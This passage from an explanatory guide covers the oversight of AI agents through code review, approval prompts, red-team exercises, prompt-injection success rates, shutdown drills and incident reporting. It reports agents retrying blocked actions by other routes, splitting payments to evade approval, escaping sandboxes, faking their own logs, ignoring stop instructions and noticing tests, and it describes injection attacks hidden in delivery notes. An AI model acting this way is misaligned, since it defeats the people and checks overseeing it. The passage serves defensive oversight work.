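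*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes per engineer. By April 2026 the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

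The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and some of the lost reviews may have been of little use. But developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a fault. If an agent gives a program more access than it needs, the program will still work, and nobody will have a reason to undo the change until an attacker finds the extra access.

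Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company. Among those asked about keeping up with reviews, 56 per cent said it had become harder and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Many also said individual changes had grown too large. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because people turn to it when they are already overloaded.

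The developers found it most helpful when authors reviewed their own work before submitting it and explained its purpose. At the shop, the developer who set the task would read the agent's change first, remove anything they hadn't asked for and write two sentences about what the change is for. This also takes time, but that developer already knows what the change should do, whereas a reviewer would have to work it out.

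### Approving out of habit

Overloaded reviewers can catch up by approving changes without reading them. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source software approved 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth. They also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study did not measure their quality directly. The researchers think habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less. They suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check some changes after a long run of approvals.

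Coding agents also ask for approval while they work, for instance before they run a command or open a file. This check is separate from code review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among careful code reviewers and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

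Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives the shop little reason to expect that a talk about other companies' accidents will make its developers review actions more carefully.

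Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Using both would have stopped 943, just six more than the classifier alone.

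Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own systems might do better. In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Plans appear less often than commands and are easier to have an opinion about, which suggests that people can still pay attention when a decision deserves it.

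Many permission requests are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information. For example, it might show a short command that runs a script without showing that the script deletes a folder.

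Many approval requests are unnecessary if the agent works in a sandbox. The shop's coding agent could edit and test a copy of the harness without asking anyone, and request approval only to move a change out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that sandboxes need a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Review by risk, not by author

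Newman and colleagues cite opposing rules on human review. The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code, while guidelines from OWASP and the Debian software project require a human to review every change. Neither rule accounts for what a change can do. A change to the refund cap needs a more careful review than a typo correction on a help page.

A special rule for AI-written changes would be little better. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of changes carried an "AI-authored" label by the end, so the rule would have covered almost everything. If only senior engineers could approve those changes, a handful of people would have to review them all. The rule would also miss some problems. By Amazon's account, the engineer who followed the outdated wiki hadn't used any AI-written code, and a person who raises the refund cap by hand can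 lose the shop as much money as an agent that raises it.

Reviewers should look for different things depending on whether a person or AI wrote the change. In a study by Newman and colleagues, one developer said they check every condition in code written by a person. Another said that when AI has done the whole job, they also ask whether the change should exist at all. A team can use authorship to decide what reviewers look for, and the possible damage to decide how much review a change gets.

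The 50 daily changes might then divide like this:

| Risk | Changes a day | Example | Approval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | Reword a help page | Automatic checks; a person reads four at random, for 20 minutes each | 80 minutes |
| Medium | 12 | Add a field to the order lookup | One reviewer, for 20 minutes | 240 minutes |
| High | 3 | Change the refund cap | Two reviewers, for 40 minutes each | 240 minutes |

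The total is 560 minutes, or 9.3 hours, instead of 16.7. The most dangerous changes get four times as much attention as before, and two reviewers can finish with time for other work. The numbers are invented, and the saving depends on most changes being harmless. A fixed rule should assign each change to a tier based on the files and systems it touches, because a coding agent could describe a dangerous edit as routine. The random sample helps reviewers find changes in the low tier that belong in a higher one. At four a day, a reviewer reads 80 of these changes in a month of 20 working days. If one in 20 were in the wrong tier, the reviewer would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one misplaced change.

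### Actions that nobody can undo

Approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as deleting data, paying money or publishing something. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for these. The request should describe the effect as well as the command. For example, "Delete the table of 2.3 million orders; the last backup is nine hours old" helps the reviewer judge what could be lost. A program should fill in those figures from the database, since the agent's description may be wrong.

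For the most harmful actions, a delay can be more dependable than a second confirmation. The database could mark a table as deleted but keep it for seven days, so that after a mistaken approval the shop would spend an hour on repairs instead of losing its order history. The coding agent must not be able to shorten that period.

After a refusal, agents often look for another way to complete the task. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that tried a different approach after several refusals, which left the interviewee unsure whether it still respected the limit. Anthropic reports that in its own offices, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but a classifier blocked the attempt. A team should therefore forbid the outcome as well as the command, for example by preventing the coding agent's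 account from sending files outside the company.

An agent may also get around an approval requirement by taking many small steps. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested attacks on a payment system that asked for confirmation of certain payments. Splitting one payment into smaller ones worked every time without a limit on the total, and never with one. The study also simulated approval fatigue, using assumed rates, and concluded that reducing the number of requests helps only if the remaining ones are the important ones.

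### Separating the proposer from the approver

Accountants have long made sure that the person who enters an invoice isn't the one who pays it. This separation of duties means that a single error or dishonest act isn't enough to lose the money. A company can divide work between agents in the same way, with one proposing a change and another reviewing it, provided that their credentials enforce the division. If the proposing agent can also write to the live database, it can skip the review.

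PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tests a three-part approval process on Postgres, a widely used database. An "Analyst" model proposes a change. The "Actor", an ordinary program with fixed rules, tries the change on a copy of the database and is the only part that can write to the real one. An "Auditor" model then reads the results and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.

PostgresAI first let models work alone on running test databases under load. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the best score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database, and three of those attempts broke the live system. PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through the new arrangement, which blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. The company had classified those others as safe or hadn't classified them.

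PostgresAI, a vendor, was testing its own design. It calls the test retrospective and in-sample, meaning that it used changes the company already had rather than new ones. The test also included only 13 harmful changes. If these were independent, blocking 12 would be consistent with a true success rate between about 64 and almost 100 per cent. Several came from repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the uncertainty is greater than this range suggests. The result is a good reason to try the arrangement, but it doesn't show how well the arrangement would protect the shop.

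As an Auditor, Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy test results and blocked almost everything. GLM-5.3 approved a change after it ran quickly on a small table, although it would have locked a large one. At the shop, for example, the coding agent might propose that every order must have a delivery address. The simplest way to add this rule makes the database check all existing orders and prevents anyone from using the table until it finishes. This takes an instant with the 1,000 orders in the copy, but with many millions in the live database, the checkout could freeze.

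A second agent doesn't help much as a reviewer if it makes the same mistakes as the first. AWS recommends that the agent that wrote the code should not review it, and suggests using a different model where practical, because even a fresh session of the same model may have the same blind spots. The shop should also give the reviewing agent the full change and the test results, because a summary by the coding agent would leave out whatever that agent had overlooked. The two human reviewers still decide on the three high-risk changes a day, and they need to know how many orders the test copy contained.

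## Red-team exercises for agents

Reviewers mostly look for faults they have already thought of, and an attacker may think of others. In a red-team exercise, people with permission try to make a system fail so that its owners learn about weaknesses before an attacker does. For the refund agent, the system includes the model, the harness, the limits in the payment system and the staff who are supposed to notice problems.

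### Kinds of exercise

| Exercise | What happens | What the team can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack test before release | People spend several days trying to make a copy of the agent do harm | Weaknesses that nobody had listed | Whether later changes open new ones |
| Continuous automated test | Software attacks a copy every night and scores the results | How often known kinds of attack work, and whether a change has made them work more often | Which harms nobody has thought of |
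| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through an invented incident | Gaps in the plan, such as a missing phone number | Whether the software works as they believe |
| Live drill | Somebody sets off a harmless fault and the staff on duty respond | How long detection and shutdown take | How the staff would handle a very different fault |
| Bounty programme | Outsiders earn money for each weakness they can demonstrate | What strangers with other skills can find | How many weaknesses remain |

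A discussion exercise is the easiest way to start. At the shop, it might take an hour. The organiser announces that it is 11 p.m. on a Saturday, the agent has paid out $4,000 since nine, and the support lead, who can disable its account, is on a plane. If nobody in the room knows who else can disable the account, the shop has found a serious fault without attacking any system.

Attack tests take more work, and large companies automate part of it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The team wrote a free tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of an attack, sends them and scores the replies, which also helps to estimate how often a failure occurs. People still decide which harms matter and design attacks that combine several weaknesses.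 The team also distinguishes red teaming, which can discover harms that no test covers yet, from benchmarking, which compares models on an existing set of problems.

Bounty programmes for agents are newer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections that work against the harnesses companies use. The security company Gray Swan runs it, and several AI developers sponsor it. A small company couldn't attract as many participants, but it could pay a few outsiders to attack a test copy of its agent.

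A few outside testers can easily miss a weakness. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 per cent solved the introductory task, but only about 34 per cent solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. If the shop hired three such players and each had a 34 per cent chance of finding a similar weakness, there would be a 29 per cent chance that none of them found it. The contest also suggests that layered defences are worth building, since they stopped most of the players.

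### An exercise on the refund agent

Suppose the shop sets aside a week to attack the refund agent, well before its release. The first step is to write a page that states the scope. The testers may attack the agent, its tools and everything it reads, including delivery notes and photographs, but must leave alone such things as the live payment system, real customers and the model supplier's servers. The page also gives the dates, the testers' names and the phone number of someone who can stop the exercise at any time. The head of engineering signs it, because an attack without permission may be a crime even when the attacker means well. Somebody should also check that the supplier's terms allow such tests.

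The testers then need a safe copy of the agent, with invented customers and a payment system that records refunds without moving money. The copy's credentials must not work anywhere else. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so nobody should assume that an agent will stay inside one. Anthropic has measured this tendency in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could not be solved any other way, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

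The copy should otherwise match the real agent as closely as possible. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, when a safety filter flags certain requests to the model, an older model answers instead. In one series of attacks on coding agents, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. A team that had tested Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed this weakness.

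Models may also behave differently if they can tell that they are in a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An inbox full of attacks about orders from "Test Customer 1" is an obvious clue, so the shop should mix the attacks with ordinary complaints.

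Next, the testers choose the attacker's goals. Microsoft's team recommends starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, since a list of clever techniques may lead to findings that don't matter. For the refund agent, the goals might be to:

- get a refund on an order that doesn't qualify
- get more than $5,000 out of the shop in 24 hours
- learn another customer's address
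- stop the agent from serving honest customers

The testers needn't be AI researchers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. A support worker who has read thousands of dishonest emails would be a good tester. The team should also attack the ordinary software around the model. One Microsoft product could have exposed internal systems because it used an outdated video component. One tester should play an honest customer who writes confusing emails, since the agent can lose money even when nobody is attacking it.

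The team agrees on the scoring before the first attack. Each attempt at a forbidden refund can end in one of four ways:

1. The agent doesn't request it.
2. The agent requests it, but a limit stops it.
3. The refund goes through, and an alert reaches someone.
4. The refund goes through, and nobody notices.

The scorer should check the payment records rather than rely on the agent's own account. The scoring method can also change the result considerably. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged that 19.6 per cent of attacks had compromised the agent, while fixed rules gave 15.4 per cent. When an attack works, the testers repeat it, perhaps 20 times, to see how reliable it is.

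At the debrief, the testers show the developers what they did, and together they work out which limit should have stopped each attack. Microsoft's red team only finds the weaknesses, and the product teams get the resources to fix them. The shop's list might look like this:

| Finding | How often | Fix | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a delivery note led the agent to skip the order check | 6 of 20 runs | The payment system rejects any refund without a matching order lookup | Payments engineer | Before release |
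| An honest email about two orders led to a refund on the wrong one | 4 of 20 runs | The harness opens a separate case for each order | Harness developer | Before release |
| The $4,000 alert went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night | Every time | The alert phones whoever is on duty | Support lead | One week |

A new line in the system prompt would be a quicker but weaker fix for the first finding. The testers then attack again, because a fix can fail or cause a new problem. Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times with its Phi-3 models.

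Finally, the team turns each finding into a permanent test. It saves the email or delivery note, the state of the order, the correct outcome and the number of runs. It adds a few rewordings, so that the agent can't pass only because a filter recognises one sentence. It also adds a legitimate refund request that resembles the attack, in case the fix makes the agent refuse valid refunds. The team runs these tests with its other security cases before every change.

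### Where attack success rates stand

As of December 2026, the best models resist most prompt injections, and some others resist hardly any. Gray Swan's public tracker measures the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks will succeed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a chance of 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Claude models not far behind, and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that anyone can download generally did worse than closed ones. If the shop switched to a downloadable model to save money, it could become much easier to rob without any change to its own code.

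These rates depend heavily on who attacks and how often. Most of the attacks used to measure them come from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest competition with published results. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the competition, and the institute coordinated the judging with its US counterpart. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded.

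The success rate was 12.7 per cent when counted by user session instead of by attempt. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an improper payment, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. When the researchers replayed the best attacks, most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

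Gray Swan's next competition on hidden attacks, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter standard. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 464 people succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most real attackers know less, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one message.

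The competition also showed that the source of a team's test attacks matters. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The shop would therefore learn very little if its agent resisted every attack in a public collection of attacks on weak models.

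Developers now use attacks from these competitions to test new models. In September, Anthropic reported that 0.1 per cent of single attacks and 1.0 per cent of series of 15 succeeded against Fable 5.1. Among the other companies' models it compared, the lowest rate for series of 15 was 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. Results like these go out of date quickly. In July, the figure for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0 per cent, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September it was 4.8 per cent, after Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios and changed part of the set-up.

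OpenAI's results also show that outside material is the greater danger. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes a similar gap for the earlier GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is more relevant to the shop because its refund agent reads emails from strangers.

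Resisting attacks by outsiders is also different from refusing a malicious request from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An organization that lets employees instruct an agent should separately test how the agent handles malicious requests from them.

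### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose the shop's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than about 1 per cent, but they can't rule out 1 per cent itself. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n attempts without a success, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

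If the shop receives 50 hostile emails a day, a rate of 1 per cent allows up to one success every two days. At $200 each, that comes to $36,500 a year. To be equally confident of no more than one success a month, or one in 1,500 hostile emails, the testers would need about 4,500 attempts without a success.

The attempts also have to be independent, so repeating an attack is no substitute for trying a new one. If the testers try 30 different attacks ten times each, the result is closer to 30 trials than to 300. Even if all 30 attacks fail, almost one attack in ten could still work.

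The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as 2.3 per cent, even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do. In Anthropic's September test of 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven without extra safeguards and in none with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

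Even the 1 per cent limit is too hopeful, because it assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers adapt and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Attackers can also reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first beaten, at least half worked again. If a thief finds an attack that works half the time and sends it in 50 emails in a day, the agent will pay about 25 refunds, or $5,000. That is the whole daily cap, compared with the limit of $100 a day implied by the test.

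Attackers can also improve their methods, and automated ones improve quickly. Gray Swan trained two versions of an attacking program on the same 40 coding scenarios, the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5, the first version succeeded in 2.7 per cent of its attempts and the second in 90.9 per cent. Against Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 9.3 to 56.9 per cent. With a safeguard that inspects what the agent reads, the second version's rate was 12.8 per cent. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since the program had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A thief who attacks the shop has no copy of the agent to practise on. But each agent was the same against both versions, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

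Repeating an attack doesn't always work. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, success would have been almost certain within 30. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, and a team can't know in advance which of its own weaknesses will be hard to exploit.

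The shop should therefore use attack rates to compare two versions of the agent, or two suppliers, but not to estimate its losses. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted text could produce any output. On that assumption, the most important result of the exercise is that the payment system blocked the refund that would have exceeded the cap.

### Practising the shutdown

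A live drill tests the people and controls that take over once an attack has worked. At the shop, the organiser could place a few orders in the shop's own name, so that no money leaves the business, and have the agent refund them in a suspicious pattern. The organiser would lower the alert threshold for that hour so that these refunds trigger an alert. The organiser then records when the first odd refund went out, when the alert reached someone, when that person decided to act and when the agent could no longer pay.

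If the shutdown takes 50 minutes in all, an agent that handles 2,000 emails a day would handle about 70 more before it stops. A slow shutdown matters most for harm that the daily cap doesn't limit, such as disclosing customers' addresses.

The staff must also check that the shutdown worked. They send one more refund request from the agent's account and confirm that the payment system rejects it. They also look for refunds that were already queued and for a second copy of the agent that a developer left running. Then the support workers answer emails by hand for half an hour. If they no longer know how to look up an order without the agent, the shop will hesitate to switch it off in a real emergency.

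The first drill should be announced, so that people can learn the procedure without embarrassment. Later drills can surprise the staff on duty, as long as the head of support knows about them and can call them off. At least one should take place at night or on a weekend, when the usual experts are away. An ordinary support worker should be the one to switch the agent off, since support workers will probably notice a problem first. After doing it once, they may find it easier to do again when they only suspect a problem.

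### Who sees the findings

The testers should send their report to the product team and the review board at the same time. If it goes to the product manager first, serious findings may be softened before the board reads them. Owners of other agents also need to know, because the same attack may work on their agents. For example, an attack through a delivery note may also work on the agent that plans deliveries. Everyone should be able to see what went wrong and who is fixing it, but only the few people who need to reproduce the problem should have the text of a working attack.

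Developers learn more by taking part in a red-team exercise than by reading the report. A developer who spends an afternoon attacking a colleague's agent will probably look differently at the next tool they build. Developers also know about shortcuts that an outsider might take days to discover. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together and continually test each other's changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would. But developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own agent, because they tend to overlook the same weaknesses they missed when building it. Managers should keep findings out of performance reviews, because otherwise developers have a good reason to argue for a narrow scope.

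Red teaming can easily become a performance. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice in industry and research and found that people used the term to mean very different things. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". At the shop, this could happen without anybody being dishonest. The manager might exclude the payment system because its engineers are busy. The exercise might start two days before the launch, too late to fix anything. The testers, hoping to be rehired, might reuse last year's attacks and report that they found no critical weaknesses.

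A reader can often spot a red-team exercise that isn't genuine by asking how many attempts the testers made, what they weren't allowed to attack and what changed as a result. A genuine exercise may find nothing, but the report should then describe the attacks in enough detail for the board to judge how hard the testers tried. The board should not accept the supplier's published attack success rate as a substitute, since it covers only the model.

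Outside testers with deep access can also discover which activity nobody is watching, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in 2026. An outsider who emails the refund agent will learn whether it pays, but may need to read the logs and settings to notice that the alert has been going to a former employee.

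## Reporting incidents and near misses

If the refund agent starts paying a thief on a Saturday night, the support worker on duty needs to know whether to report the odd refunds, whom to call and whether they may switch the agent off. The shop should decide all this before it releases the agent. OpenAI's incident plans, for example, include thresholds for escalation, response leads and on-call rotas, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But a plan only helps once somebody notices the problem. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

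### What to decide in advance

For the shop, an incident is any event in which the agent, or a person acting on its output, costs somebody money, discloses data or goes beyond what the review board approved. If a limit or an alert colleague stopped it in time, it is a near miss. Small faults, such as the agent looking up the same order twice, need a separate category that doesn't require a report, or staff will have too many reports to handle. A useful test is whether the event would have done harm if one more safeguard had been missing.

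Severity levels tell people how fast to react. The shop might use three:

| Level | Harm done | Near miss at the same level | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent puts a customer's address on a stranger's bank statement | The agent tries to, but the payment system rejects the text | Stop the agent; phone the head of engineering and the data lawyer at any hour |
| Serious | An outsider tricks the agent into paying refunds | The payment system rejects a $500 refund that an email demanded | Stop the agent; phone the engineer on duty |
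| Minor | The agent refunds the wrong one of a customer's two orders | A support worker catches the mistake before the money leaves | Correct it and record it the same day |

Until someone has read the logs, the team responds to a near miss as if the harm had occurred, because other attempts may have succeeded. For example, the payment system may have rejected one request for $500 but paid 20 others for $200 each. Whoever notices the problem sets the initial severity level, choosing the higher one when unsure, and an engineer can lower it later.

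Any support worker on duty should be able to stop the agent. At 2,000 emails a day, stopping it for an hour leaves staff about 83 emails, which take about four hours to handle at three minutes each. If staff time costs $25 an hour, an unnecessary stop costs about $100. Stopping the agent before a thief reaches the daily cap saves up to $5,000, so stopping could pay for itself even if only one suspicion in 50 were right. The agent can stay off until its owner and a security reviewer agree to restart it.

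Teams have to stop an agent through its accounts, because it may not respond to a message asking it to stop. *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (Landymore) describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw control of her computer, and it nearly wiped her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. *Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak* gives a likely reason it began deleting emails. In long sessions, an agent compresses older text to make room and can lose an instruction such as "don't delete".

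To cut off the refund agent, the person on duty would:

1. Disable its account in the payment system, then its account in the order database.
2. End its open sessions, since a session can outlive the password that started it.
3. Cancel any refunds still in the queue.
4. Replace every other key the agent could read, in case an attacker copied one.

Nobody should delete the agent or restart its server yet, because that may destroy evidence. The shop needs to save:

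- the system prompt, the email and everything else the model received, in order
- the versions of the model and harness, and their settings
- each tool call, with its values, result and time
- the full text of any document the agent retrieved, because somebody may edit the original
- the agent's memory
- each approval, with the approver's name and what the screen showed them

The shop has to pause routine deletion of these records and should ask its supplier the same day to keep the supplier's logs. The records should be stored on a system that the agent can't write to. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

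### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report.

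Accounts differ on how much the agent did unprompted. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), wrote that the agent should have shown its reply only to the engineer who asked for it, but that it wasn't clear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway. A Meta spokesperson, Clayton, stressed that the agent took no technical action beyond posting advice, which a person could also have done. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, doesn't mention the forum and describes an engineer who asked the agent a routine question and followed its plan. The Information's version is probably the most reliable, since it draws on the incident report. But we would need the engineer's original request and the tool's approval settings to know whether the agent broke an instruction or did what its configuration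 allowed.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the data had stayed inside the company, which doesn't quite mean that nobody looked at it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who saw no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access, while The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* attributes much the same assurance to Meta's spokesperson. They may both be right, but an insider's impression is a different kind of evidence from a company's defence of itself.

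Clayton also said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". That may be true, but Engadget reports that Meta's own report mentioned other, unspecified causes. There should also have been some safeguard besides one person's judgment against a change that opens user data to the wrong engineers. Engineers who read such a statement about a colleague may hesitate to report the next mistake.

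The agent did its damage through a person who followed its advice. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the safety company RAIDS AI, said the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Limiting what the agent itself could change would therefore not have been enough, and a company that recorded only agents' direct changes to its systems would have missed the case. If nobody had followed the advice, the unapproved post would have been a near miss, and reporting it would have given Meta the chance to find out why its agent could post at all.

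### Learning from near misses

Near misses often have the same causes as accidents, and people can learn from them with less harm. The airline industry learned this through a fatal crash. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

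The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened and gives a name and phone number, so an analyst can call with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the name on it, stamped as a receipt. Analysts send urgent hazards to the FAA and publish lessons in a monthly bulletin.

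The FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't rely on it after another recent violation. NASA has received more than two million reports. How many accidents they have prevented is hard to say, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since people choose what to send in.

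The shop can copy most of this. Reports should go to someone who doesn't set the reporter's pay, such as the security champion, and the form should take three minutes to fill in. The shop should promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly. The reporter should hear within a week what changed, or why nothing did. Confidentiality is harder to copy. If four people work the evening shift, everyone will guess who wrote the report, so reporters will have to rely more on the promise not to punish.

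Sharing near misses between companies is even harder, but the events of 2026 are a good argument for it. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during evaluations. It already had the evidence, but apparently nobody there had looked for such attacks until a competitor disclosed one.

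### Thousands of small deviations

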